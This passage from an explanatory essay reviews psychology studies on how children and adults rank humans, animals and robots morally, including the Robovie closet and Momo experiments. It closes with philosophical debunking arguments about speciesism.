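In *How children and adults value different animal lives*, the medicine-ranking study from the previous section, Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza examined what guides children's choices when species matters less to them. They asked 241 children in Lancashire, England, and 152 adults to rank 19 kinds of being, including humans. Children aged 6 to 8 put the dog first, whereas children aged 8 to 10 and adults put the human first. These are median rankings, so many individuals will have chosen differently.

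Participants also rated each being's traits. The table shows how closely each trait was associated with an animal's place in the ranking. A positive number means animals with more of the trait got medicine sooner.

| Trait | Ages 6–8 | Ages 8–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to humans | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Good-looking | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Intelligent | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Feels pain | −0.03 | −0.34 | 0.69 |
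| Tastes good | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dangerous | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

These correlations cover only the 18 animals, so any between about −0.47 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance. Intelligence correlated more strongly with the ranking in each older age group, which fits the American snow study better than the Spanish one. Similarity to humans mattered at every age, but adults associated it mostly with intelligence and the capacity for pain, while the older children associated it with intelligence and looks.

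This doesn't mean that children don't care about suffering. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza asked how much pain an animal would feel if someone hit, kicked or stepped on it, and children thought that smaller animals would feel more. That answer is reasonable if one imagines stepping on a worm and then on an elephant, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording may have encouraged it.

### Learning from the use of animals

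Many psychologists think that people learn to put humans first from the way society uses animals. *The development of humans' moral views of other animals* (McGuire, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) links adults' human-centred judgements to the exploitation of animals as a resource. *Values Over Virtues* (2025) cites the cultural importance of food as an influence on how children learn to eat some animals while still caring for others. On this account, people who eat pigs but think it wrong to hurt them can ease the conflict by deciding that pigs matter less.

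*The Development of Speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022) compared three age groups in England. Each of the 479 participants sorted a picture of a pig, a cow or a chicken as "food", "pet" or "object". They also rated how well people should treat various beings, how acceptable it is to eat animals, and how much they agreed with speciesist statements such as "Humans can use animals in any way they want to".

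| Measure | Ages 9–12 | Ages 18–21 | Ages 29–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the farm animal food, of those who said food or pet (%) | 51 | 67 | 80 |
| Speciesism (1–7) | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| How well people should treat pigs (1–5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How well people should treat dogs (1–5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How well people should treat humans (1–5) | 4.47 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Acceptability of eating animals (1–6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |

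All three groups largely agreed on how well people should treat dogs. Their views on pigs differed by age, and children thought pigs should be treated no worse than humans. This fits the idea that people come to value an animal less because they eat it.

Adults also seem to set aside facts that make eating meat uncomfortable. Kozachenko and Piazza (2024) tested this in *How bad is it to eat an intelligent chicken?*, which reports two studies with 148 children and 410 adults. According to Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age*, participants in one study read about either chickens or kakapos, a bird native to New Zealand, and were told that the birds were either very intelligent or not intelligent at all. In general, adults thought it worse to harm a kakapo than a chicken. Children generally made no distinction, but they too thought it worse to kill a kakapo for food. Kozachenko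 and Piazza found that only adults disregarded intelligence in the self-serving way that earlier research had found among meat eaters.

So the use of animals plausibly affects how adults think about farm animals, but there are several reasons to doubt that it fully explains why the priority for humans grows with age.

Most young children know that people eat animals, and most eat meat themselves. In the Lancashire study, 91 per cent of the children aged 6 to 8 knew that people eat chickens and 80 per cent knew that they eat pigs. Of all the children in the study, 97 per cent ate meat. Half of the children in McGuire's study sorted a farm animal as a pet. Many of them probably knew that it was also food, but the task didn't allow both answers.

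Among those children, calling the animal food was almost unrelated to speciesism (r = −0.04), whereas among adults the two were modestly related (r = 0.25). If seeing animals as food makes people speciesist, the effect doesn't seem to have begun by the age of ten. The children aged 8 to 10 in Lancashire even gave medicine sooner to the animals they thought would taste good. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza suggest that these children had begun to value animals for their usefulness, which is a human-centred reason but one that gives pigs a higher priority.

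The priority for humans over animals that people in these countries don't eat also grows with age. In the boats study, the difference between children's and adults' bias scores was larger for dogs (9.65 points) than for pigs (7.72). This comparison is imperfect because adults were already near the maximum for pigs, which left less room for a difference. The priority for humans over monkeys also grows with age in Spain and the United States. Children's concern for robots, which aren't food either, seems to decline with age too.

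Adolescents don't fit a simple learning account either. Caviola and colleagues cite evidence that people devalue animals particularly strongly in adolescence. It comes from a comparison in which 89 adolescents, with an average age of 13.5, scored higher on speciesism than 113 adults and thought that people should treat farm animals less well. Yet the adolescents were less likely than the adults to say that society sees farm animals as food. If people became steadily more speciesist the longer they lived among those who eat animals, the adults should have scored highest. Adolescents may instead try to make sense of how differently people treat different animals by adopting a crude rule, which many of them later relax. Agreement with speciesist statements may also develop differently from rescue choices, since older adults in the boats study put humans before dogs more strongly than younger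 ones did.

The learning account could still be right if people adopt a general principle that humans come first, rather than a separate excuse for each animal they eat, and apply it to dogs and monkeys too. But people could learn that principle without eating any meat, from religion, the law, or hearing adults discuss who matters. Marshall and colleagues give such social learning as one of three possible explanations. Another is that older children understand better that helping one party can mean failing another, though this seems less relevant to the boats task, in which the experimenter explained what each choice meant. The third is that social experience refines ideas such as kinship and distance.

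Wilks et al. describe the view that humans matter far more than animals as "likely socially acquired", partly because it appears so late. But lateness is weak evidence for learning, since puberty also comes late and isn't learned. Better evidence would come from following the same children from about age eight to twenty, some in vegetarian families and some in families that eat meat. If the priority for humans grew equally in both groups, eating animals could hardly be its main cause.

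### Does the moral circle widen or narrow?

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that, over history, reason has led people to extend moral concern from family and tribe to all of humanity. Some psychologists think individual children go through a similar change. In Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, children come to recognise through reasoning that every human has value. There is evidence that children's moral concern does widen. As they get older, they give more stickers to strangers and become more willing to give up their own resources to correct an inequality that affects others.

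Marshall and colleagues argue that concern can also narrow with age. Besides the research on animals and on duties to strangers, they describe a study by Marshall and Wilks in which American children aged five to nine, and adults, judged whether a bystander had to help someone nearby or far away. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say the bystander had to help, whatever the distance. They often mentioned how serious the situation was, for instance that the person might have a broken leg. Older children more often said that nobody has to help, and one explained that "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

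That answer doesn't quite fit the idea of a shrinking circle of concern. A child who thinks that helping is always optional may care about distant people as much as near ones, but believe in fewer duties. The studies of strangers and of distance also asked about one person in need at a time, so they don't show whom children would put first. Marshall and colleagues limit their claim to judgements about helping and protecting, and don't claim that concern narrows in every respect. They consider the evidence on how children behave too mixed for firm conclusions.

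Researchers have interpreted *The developmental origins of moral concern*, a 2018 study by Neldner and colleagues, differently. In *Caring for the sick and casting out villains*, a University of Queensland press release about the study, the researchers suggest that children are "becoming more inclusive as they grow". But *Becoming Speciesist* and Marshall and colleagues both cite the study, together with a 2023 follow-up, as evidence that older children place fewer animals at the centre of their moral circles. The follow-up, *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care*, by Neldner, Wilks and colleagues, describes the earlier result more neutrally, as a shift towards adults' preferences.

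The 2018 study supports parts of both descriptions. Total concern didn't change with age, but older children put fewer of the 24 pictures in the circle for things they didn't care about at all, which is the main evidence for widening. The researchers analyzed this pattern only after noticing it in the data.

The evidence that animals fall in rank with age is less direct. When the researchers examined each picture separately, cats were the only animals for which concern fell significantly with age. Concern also fell for plates, and rose for trees, sick children and people in wheelchairs. The gap between humans and other living things grew from 0.20 to 0.57 on the statistical model's scale, but this seems to be partly because older children cared more about vulnerable humans. The gap between pets and food animals shrank, although an account based on eating animals would predict that it grows.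 In McGuire's study, by contrast, adults distinguished more sharply than children between dogs and pigs. Perhaps the gap narrows in childhood and widens again later, or perhaps caring about an animal differs from thinking that people should treat it well.

A child's moral circle can grow to include more beings even as she comes to favor humans more strongly over some animals. Suppose a four-year-old cares a lot about her best friend and her cat, and not at all about spiders. At ten, she still cares a lot about her friend but only a little about the cat, and she now cares a little about spiders too. If "a lot" counts as 3, "a little" as 2 and "not at all" as 1, her total is 7 at both ages. If she had to choose between a boat carrying her friend and one carrying her cat, she would now be more likely to save her friend first, but her choice wouldn't show that she had started to care about spiders.

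## Do children rank robots with people, animals or things?

Most children place robots between living beings and ordinary objects. They think harming a robot is worse than harming a phone or a broom, but less bad than harming a person or a pet. By age 14 or 15, many rank robots closer to objects than younger children do, and adults think a shove hurts a robot no more than it hurts a toy bear. These judgements are about how people should treat a robot, not whom to save first.

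### Robovie goes into the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot called Robovie. For about 15 minutes, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, talked about coral, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess, and said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and the child then answered questions for 50 minutes. The table gives the percentages who took Robovie's side on some of these questions.

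| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
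| Robovie should have the vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

When asked about putting a person in the closet in a similar situation, 98 per cent of the children said it would not be all right. All the children thought it was fine to put a broom there. The figure for Robovie, 54 per cent, is about halfway between the two, but many children didn't place the robot in the middle. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their answers, 29 scored high on questions about Robovie's mind, its social life and its moral claims, while 25 had moderate to low scores on all three.

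Few children thought Robovie had a right not to be owned or sold. People also buy and sell dogs, so this doesn't rank Robovie below animals. The wording may also have affected the answers, because a child who tends to say "yes" to adults would agree both that Robovie can vote and that someone can own it. The nine-year-olds did roughly that. The closet question avoided this problem by asking whether it was "all right or not all right".

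The children were much more protective when the owners were aliens. When asked to imagine aliens landing on an Earth where only robots lived, 63 per cent said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie. Kahn and colleagues designed this story to remove human interests from the question, and it may have revealed concern that the other questions did not. But it also cast the aliens as invaders, which could have made the children more sympathetic to the robots. In the same story, 79 per cent objected to crushing Robovie for recycling. A child might also object to crushing an expensive computer because it would be wasteful, a problem that Kahn and colleagues point out in earlier research on AIBO, a robot dog.

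The test for the closet was stricter. For an objection to count as moral, the child had to object even if the closet was in a country where people routinely put robots in closets, and had to give a reason such as fairness to Robovie or its welfare. Thirty-one per cent of the children met this standard for Robovie and 74 per cent for a person.

The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers overall, while the 15-year-olds showed clearly less concern. On a scale of 14 moral questions, the average was 8.3 for the 9-year-olds, 8.9 for the 12-year-olds and 5.6 for the 15-year-olds. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. By their own grouping, however, only 12 of the 30 (40%) were in the two groups that scored high on mind and social life and at least moderately on moral claims.

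At most 4 per cent of the children spoke up for Robovie while it pleaded and the experimenter led it away. The others may have been reluctant to contradict an adult in a laboratory, so their silence isn't strong evidence of indifference. Still, it takes less commitment to judge afterwards that something was wrong than to try to stop it.

### A person, a pet, a robot and a phone

The Robovie closet study didn't compare the robot with an animal. The 2019 study by Sommer and colleagues, discussed earlier, in which children found it equally wrong to physically harm a dog and a child, also included robots and objects. According to *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023), the children were 4 to 10 years old, and the "harm" was placing a box over the living being, robot or object. The children thought robots deserved better treatment than non-living things but not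 as good as living ones. Older children found harming objects and animal-shaped robots more acceptable than younger children did, but concern for humanoid robots and living beings didn't change with age.

Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, had the same children judge a person, a pet, a robot and a phone, which allows a more detailed ranking. She tested 120 children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. Sixty of them met Momo, a commercially available robot with a smartphone app for a face. Momo told them about its hobbies, danced and made a fart joke. One of the researcher's assistants then came in, asked Momo "How are you?" five times, got the wrong answer each time, and hit the robot on the head with a book.

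The children judged this act and then imagined someone hitting a person, a pet and a basic phone that could only call and text. Shen counted how many objected for the sake of the one being hit. As with Robovie, children were counted only if they objected even where hitting was the custom and gave a reason such as the feelings or welfare of the one being hit. They also rated how serious the hitting was, from 1 ("all right") to 9 ("not all right").

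| Measure | Age | Person | Pet | Robot | Basic phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said hitting was not all right (%) | 8–9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Said hitting was not all right (%) | 14–15 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 47 |
| Objected for its own sake (%) | 8–9 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 3 |
| Objected for its own sake (%) | 14–15 | 97 | 100 | 43 | 0 |
| Seriousness (1–9) | 8–9 | 8.50 | 8.33 | 7.37 | 5.10 |
| Seriousness (1–9) | 14–15 | 8.77 | 8.57 | 5.80 | 3.83 |

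Saying it is "not all right" to hit something is weak evidence that a child gives it moral standing. Seventy per cent of the younger children said it was not all right to hit a phone, but only one of them objected for the phone's sake. The others were presumably thinking about damage to somebody's property. Children can object to hitting a robot for the same reason. Of all the children in the study who didn't object for Momo's own sake, 60 per cent still rated the hitting at 5 or more, and all of those had mentioned people's welfare, usually their material welfare.

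On the seriousness scale, the younger children rated hitting the robot about two thirds of the way from hitting the phone to hitting the person, and the older children rated it only 40 per cent of the way. The rating for the phone also fell with age, by 1.3 points compared with 1.6 for the robot, so older children seem to take hitting any machine less seriously. The change in their reasons is more specific to robots, because hardly any children of either age had objected for the phone's sake.

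Momo's body made a difference too. The other 60 children met Momo only as a talking face on a smartphone. When someone hit it, 47 per cent of the younger children and 17 per cent of the older ones objected for Momo's sake, at most about half the proportions among children who met the robot.

Some children said that Momo's feelings were artificial but still mattered. A 14-year-old said that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Shen classed these answers as moral reasons. If they are excluded, along with answers that only mentioned Momo's ability to have emotions, the share of children who objected for the robot's sake to hitting it falls to 77 per cent of the younger children and 30 per cent of the older ones.

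Combining these studies gives a rough ranking: children think it is most wrong to hurt people and familiar pets, less wrong to hurt robots with bodies, and least wrong to hurt phones and brooms. This order fits research by Melson and colleagues, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which 86 per cent of children granted moral standing to a live dog and 76 per cent to AIBO.

The distances between the ranks are much less certain than the order. Almost every younger child in Shen's study objected for the robot's sake to hitting it, while fewer than a third of the children in the Robovie study objected on similar grounds to putting the robot in the closet. Hitting a robot on the head is more obviously harmful than putting it away, so the difference between the acts explains part of this gap. The children in Shen's study also judged the robot, Momo, first, just after watching somebody hit it, but only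 imagined the person, the pet and the phone. Watching the robot being hit may have raised its ratings.

It is also unclear whether children think of robots as a kind of person or animal, or as something new. When Kahn and colleagues asked children if Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent wouldn't choose. One child called it "half living, half not". They speculate that robots may form a category of their own, but children who aren't sure what a robot is could give the same answers.

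In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about machines more familiar to families than Robovie. The questions covered the mental, physical, emotional and moral features of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Neuroscience News reports that the study compared them with Nao, the humanoid robot that begged adults not to switch it off. Reinecke and colleagues cite this research when they caution that children's views of a humanoid robot may not apply to other kinds of AI. Momo gives some reason for this caution, since the same character got much less protection in the version without a body. A ranking of "robots" may therefore hide large differences between a talking humanoid and a robot vacuum cleaner.

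### The boy, the robot and the toy bear

Children might sympathize with a robot that has a face just as they would with any toy that has one, so Reinecke and colleagues included a toy bear to check this. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said whether each act had hurt Drew and, if so, how much. They also rated Drew's agency and experience, with four questions on each.

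In the second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions online. The table gives average ratings from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| Rating | Group | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency | Adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | Children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience | Adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it hurt | Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
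| How much it hurt | Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought the robot could plan and remember about as well as the boy, and adults also thought it had considerable agency. Children and adults disagreed much more about whether it could feel. Adults thought the robot had almost no capacity to feel and that the shove and the insult had hurt it very little.

Children rated the harm to the bear at 2.04 out of 3, which suggests that many of them would say almost any character with a name gets hurt when pushed. This makes the robot's rating of 2.40 less impressive. *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2021), an earlier version of the research, reports that the robot's rating wasn't significantly different from the boy's (p = 0.06) or the bear's (p = 0.055). The 2025 paper nevertheless summarises the result as children thinking that the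 robot suffered more than the bear. That may well be true, but these ratings don't establish it.

Most of the difference between children's and adults' harm ratings for the robot seems to come from children being readier to say that any artificial character can get hurt. Adults rated the robot 1.64 points lower than children did, but they also rated the bear 1.18 points lower. The gap for the robot is only 0.46 points larger, which could be due to chance, since the published tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.26 for that figure.

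Judgments about punishment separated the robot from the bear more clearly. Children thought Matt deserved nearly as much trouble for attacking the robot (2.43) as for attacking the boy (2.58), and much less for attacking the bear (1.56). Adults also seemed to want more punishment for attacking the robot than the bear, although they didn't think the robot was hurt more. Adults and some children may have been thinking of the cost of a broken robot.

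The third experiment was better designed for ranking because each of 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged all three victims. Reinecke and colleagues also replaced the question about harm with one about whether the act was okay, since a child might believe that a robot suffers and not care. On average, children rated attacking the robot 0.31 points less wrong than attacking the boy, and attacking the bear 1.14 points less wrong than attacking the boy. Even the 44 youngest children in the 2021 version distinguished all three victims, placing the robot between the boy and the bear. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided that children don't treat a robot as just another toy.

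Older children saw larger differences between the boy and the robot. The gap in experience widened by apparently about 0.34 points per year of age, the gap in agency by 0.22, and the gap in wrongness by only about 0.10. Children who thought the robot was less able to feel also tended to find the attack more acceptable, and experience predicted this better than agency did.

If children's moral judgements changed only because they stopped believing that robots feel, we might expect the judgements to change about as fast as the belief. Perhaps older children also object to pushing a robot over because somebody owns it or because pushing is bad behaviour. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether children who said "not okay" were objecting for the robot's sake.

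This decline conflicts with Sommer and colleagues' finding that concern for humanoid robots stayed the same between the ages of 4 and 10. Their test may have missed a small change, or the difference may be due to the kind of harm, since putting a box over a robot is milder than shoving it. The decline also seems to start earlier here than in the Robovie study, where the 12-year-olds were at least as protective as the 9-year-olds. Those children had met a robot that chatted with them and said it was scared, while Reinecke and colleagues showed children a picture. Older children may need that much prompting to believe a robot has feelings.

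As in the boats study, the differences between age groups might partly reflect when the children were born. The eight-year-olds who met Momo are now adults, and children today can talk to far more capable machines.

### Four tokens and a rock

A child can say that hurting a robot is wrong without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 something to lose. Each child received four tokens and could keep them to choose a prize or give some to a boy. Each child also played the same game with a robot, a toy bear and a rock.

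The researchers expected children to give most to the boy, then to the robot, and least to the bear and the rock. Children gave significantly more to the boy and to the robot than to the rock, but no other differences were significant. There was therefore no clear evidence that they were more generous to the boy than to the robot, or to the robot than to the bear. With age, children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock relative to the boy, although the change for the robot was only just significant (p < 0.047).

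Some children gave tokens to the rock. Reinecke and colleagues reason that children who were only pretending that a rock matters would not have given up tokens for it. But if giving tokens shows sincerity, these children sincerely thought a rock deserved a share. It seems more likely that they had another reason to give. An experimenter watched every decision, and a child who has learned that good children share might hand over two tokens whatever the recipient is. The researchers accept that being watched may have made the children more generous and suggest letting them give in private.

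The rock is a useful baseline because children would give it tokens only out of politeness, habit or play. Only the extra tokens they give a robot might reflect concern for it. Children gave the robot more than the rock, and those who attributed more mind to a recipient also tended to give it more. But they didn't give the robot significantly more than the bear, so these results don't show that children rank robots above toys.

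Children may also be pretending when they answer questions about a robot. The psychologist Herbert Clark compared talking to a robot with watching a play, where the audience cares about a character without mistaking the actor's grief for real grief. Kahn and colleagues think the children in their study weren't pretending, because they largely stuck to their views for more than an hour, even when asked to explain them, and their behavior toward Robovie matched what they said. They also cite a 2010 dissertation by Severson, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that something could feel. The children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo, the robot dinosaur.

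Children's answers to Severson's question are the best evidence that the belief is sincere. But "Can Pleo feel when you touch it?" is ambiguous, and a child who knows that a machine can detect touch could truthfully say yes without thinking that anything hurts. The children in Severson's study were also older than Reinecke's youngest group, and those younger children may be more likely to mix belief and play.

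Some behaviour is hard to explain as a wish to give the right answer. Shen describes an experiment in which 80 preschool children played with AIBO and a stuffed dog. They mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times, for instance by throwing it, and AIBO 39 times. They also tried to get a response from AIBO much more often. Perhaps they cared about AIBO, but they might also have been careful because it was a hard, expensive machine that moved by itself. Ayalon and colleagues describe a study in which children aged 3 and 4 were more likely to hand a robot a xylophone stick if the robot seemed to have dropped it by accident. Those children evidently treated the robot as having a goal, but helping it reach that goal doesn't require believing that it can suffer.

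A child could also sincerely believe that Drew the robot was hurt, but only within the story. Most children would say that Pinocchio was scared inside the whale, for example, without lying or playing. This explanation fits the picture of Drew well but the laboratory robots less well. Robovie talked, moved around and said that its feelings were hurt, though an operator was secretly controlling it. When an interviewer said another child had guessed this, 81 per cent of the children disagreed with the guess. They were responding to what seemed to be a very advanced robot, so it would be unfair to call their belief in its feelings mere fantasy.

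Some children, probably including many who met Robovie or Momo, seem to sincerely believe that robots have moral standing. The evidence is much weaker for the youngest children, who answered questions about robots in pictures and also readily attributed moral standing to bears and rocks.

### One sticker for a child or a robot

The studies so far measure how much concern children show for robots, people and animals, but not which they would put first. Even when the same children judged a boy, a robot and a bear, nobody had to choose between them. In the token game, children divided tokens between themselves and a recipient, never between the boy and the robot, so a child could give two tokens to each without deciding which came first.

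Ayalon and colleagues tested something closer to a conflict between a child and a robot. In their first experiment, 139 American children aged 4 to 9 heard that two characters had done a good job of cleaning up, but only one sticker was left as a prize. The experimenter could either give the sticker to one particular child or throw it away, and gave it to the child. The other character was also a child for some participants and a robot for the rest.

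Participants rated the decision from 1 ("very unfair") to 4 ("very fair"). The average was 1.53 when another child missed out and 2.05 when a robot did. They therefore judged the decision less unfair when the robot missed out, but both averages were on the unfair side of the scale.

The experimenter then asked whether to take the sticker back and throw it away. Fifty-eight per cent said yes when another child had missed out, and 41 per cent when the robot had. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). If the 41 per cent answered sincerely, a large minority would rather waste a prize than let a child have more than a robot.

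This still doesn't show that children ranked the robot and the child equally. The robot got nothing in either case, so children weren't deciding which of the two should have the sticker. Someone who strongly believes that equal work deserves an equal reward could throw the sticker away, yet give it to the child if they had to choose between the child and the robot. Children may also have followed a rule about fairness without thinking that the robot wanted a sticker.

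Younger children thought the robot would be much angrier about missing out than older children did, but participants of all ages gave similar answers about how angry another child would be. In a second experiment, which added a video of the robot's mechanical movements, participants thought the child would be more upset than the robot, and older participants again distinguished between the two more than younger ones did.

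Reinecke and colleagues leave open what children would do if protecting a robot conflicted with protecting a human. They mention the Robovie study as a hint. It involved a small conflict, because the experimenter wanted to start the interview, which meant cutting Robovie's game short. Just over half of the children thought Robovie should not have gone into the closet. But the experimenter stood to lose only a few minutes, so a child who sided with Robovie might still save a human over a robot if the human's life were at stake.

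Children judged it about as wrong to hurt a dog as a person, and less wrong to hurt a robot. This gives some reason to expect that they would choose to save a person over a robot more readily than over a dog. However, the boats study showed that similar ratings can go with very different rescue choices, and the number of robots could also matter, as the number of animals did.

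## Do these findings show who ought to be saved?

Most adults save one person rather than ten pigs, and most children do the opposite. These facts alone don't show who is right. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, points out that speciesism wouldn't be correct just because a large majority of people were speciesists. He thinks research on people's choices can help indirectly, by showing how far we can trust the intuitions behind them. Philosophers often use moral intuitions as evidence, but if something unrelated to morality produces the feeling that humans should come first, that feeling is poor evidence that they should.

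### The argument from origins

The finding that the priority for humans strengthens with age suggests the following argument:

1. Adults strongly put humans before animals because they have absorbed the customs of their society.
2. People who absorb these customs would come to put humans first whether or not humans really matter more.
3. So adults' conviction that humans matter more is unjustified, unless something else supports it.

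Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it challenges a belief by pointing to its cause. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet gives the example of Pam, who comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She no longer has a reason to believe the kangaroo is there, but to conclude that it isn't, she would need other evidence, such as a reliable burglar alarm that hasn't gone off.

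In the same way, debunking the belief that humans matter more wouldn't show that animals matter equally, so Jaquet needs a further step. Most people also believe that merely biological differences, such as skin colour, have no moral importance, and this belief conflicts with giving humans extra weight for their species. The conflict can't be settled while both beliefs seem credible, but if one turns out to have a bad origin, it is settled in favour of the other.

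The argument challenges only the belief that humans matter more because they are human. Someone who saves a person rather than a dog because the person has two small children and fifty more years to live doesn't rely on that belief, so the argument gives them no reason to choose differently.

### Does the belief come from custom?

The first premise is a psychological claim with limited evidence. Wilks et al. only suggest that adults' strong priority for humans may be a socially acquired ideology, and they consider it possible that people also have a weaker, unlearned preference for humans. If so, the argument would discredit only the learned part of the priority. It would leave something like the children's weaker priority, which was still clear when they chose between one person and one pig.

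In an earlier paper, *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet traces speciesism to one custom, eating meat, and the discomfort it causes people who also think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily.

Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. In the third, participants reported how much meat they ate. Some then read an ethical argument against eating meat, while others read about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. All rated nine statements, such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Meat-eaters who had read the ethical argument agreed more with the speciesist statements. The other two studies gave similar results.

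The effect was small. Hill and Bertrand (2020) report in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* that meat-eaters who had read the ethical material averaged between 3.8 and 4.2, and the others between 3.6 and 3.8. They argue that discomfort about eating meat may only strengthen a belief that people already hold. Similarly, if a survey before the American Civil War had found that slave owners defended slavery more fiercely after reading a moral argument against it, nobody would conclude that their discomfort was the main cause of racism.

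Jaquet replies that the other meat-eaters must have felt some discomfort too, since they also ate meat. He notes that the 81 vegetarians in the studies scored much lower, at about 2. But people who think animals matter a great deal are more likely to become vegetarians, so their views may have shaped their diet rather than the reverse. Meat-eaters who ate more meat tended to agree more with the speciesist statements, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation.

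Dogs are a further difficulty for Jaquet. Hill and Bertrand note that people who would never eat a dog still think dogs matter less than humans, which fits the adults' choices in the boats study. Jaquet could answer that people who have devalued pigs and cows come to devalue other animals too, but his experiments don't test that.

His second argument traces speciesism to a different cause: tribalism, or the tendency to favour members of one's own group. He thinks this tendency evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate, and that it would have done so whatever the moral truth was. It has also produced many false beliefs, including racist ones. People who agree more with speciesist statements also tend to hold more racist and sexist attitudes, and Jaquet thinks this is because all three stem from tribalism.

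This argument fits the developmental findings badly. Jaquet cites evidence that three-year-old white Americans already prefer white faces and that Taiwanese toddlers prefer Taiwanese ones. If the priority for humans were another case of the same tendency, it should also appear early, as Wilks et al. point out. Yet the children in their first study hardly put humans before dogs. Perhaps young children count dogs as part of the family. That would explain why they favoured humans more clearly over pigs, which few families keep, but it would also mean that tribalism doesn't always lead people to favour humans.

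Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why tribalism takes so long to turn people against dogs. Jaquet treats the two causes as complementary. He suggests subtracting what each contributes to people's confidence in speciesism, and expects less than 50 per cent to remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90 per cent confident that humans matter more, and that dissonance and tribalism contribute 30 points each. Subtracting both leaves 30 per cent, which means being 70 per cent confident that humans don't matter more. But on Jaquet's own account, a debunking argument gives no reason to disbelieve anything. Once Pam remembers the mushrooms, she should return to her earlier estimate of the chance of finding a kangaroo in her kitchen, but people don't agree on a starting point for the claim that humans matter more.

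Hopster suggests another test of speciesist intuitions. If they were quick and people gave them up on reflection, that would count against them. In Caviola and Capraro's experiment, participants put humans first more strongly when told to deliberate, so the priority given to humans doesn't look like a snap judgement that careful thought removes. This isn't strong support for the priority, though, because deliberation can also produce excuses.

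### Late beliefs and early ones

Even if adults learn to put humans first, they may have learned something true. Children also learn from other people that whales are mammals and that slavery is wrong. The way people acquired a belief undermines it only if they would have ended up with the same belief even if it were false. Science lessons mostly avoid this problem because people revise textbooks when the evidence changes.

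Customs about animals are less reliable. People who profit from farming animals or enjoy eating them have a motive to think that animals matter little, and they would have it even if animals mattered as much as we do. Wilks et al. also mention that some cultures eat dogs and others treat cows as holy, which suggests that custom is a poor guide to the value of particular animals. This variation is weaker evidence against putting humans first, since all these cultures may do that. Customs also sometimes respond to arguments. Many people now oppose unnecessary cruelty to animals, which was not always the norm. The second premise is therefore plausible, though far from certain.

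The change with age may also come from better understanding. Older children may better understand the trade-offs in helping, as Marshall and colleagues suggest, and adults may have a fuller idea of what a person loses by dying. If this explained the change, it would be a reason to trust adults more than children.

Early intuitions can be wrong, which weakens the argument from origins. That argument is sometimes tempting because children seem innocent of society's prejudices, but a preference for faces of one's own race appears by age three. Many children thought that a shove hurts a toy bear, and some gave tokens to a rock.

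Upbringing also shapes children's concern for animals. Wilks et al. note that young children in the cities of rich countries mostly see animals portrayed as very positive and humanlike, and often know little about how meat is produced. A child who has grown up with stories about friendly talking pigs would probably care about pigs whether or not pigs mattered morally. An opponent of speciesism who appeals to children's choices therefore faces the same kind of debunking argument. Jaquet quotes the philosopher Guy Kahane, who says that debunkers must first rule out a similar influence on their own belief.

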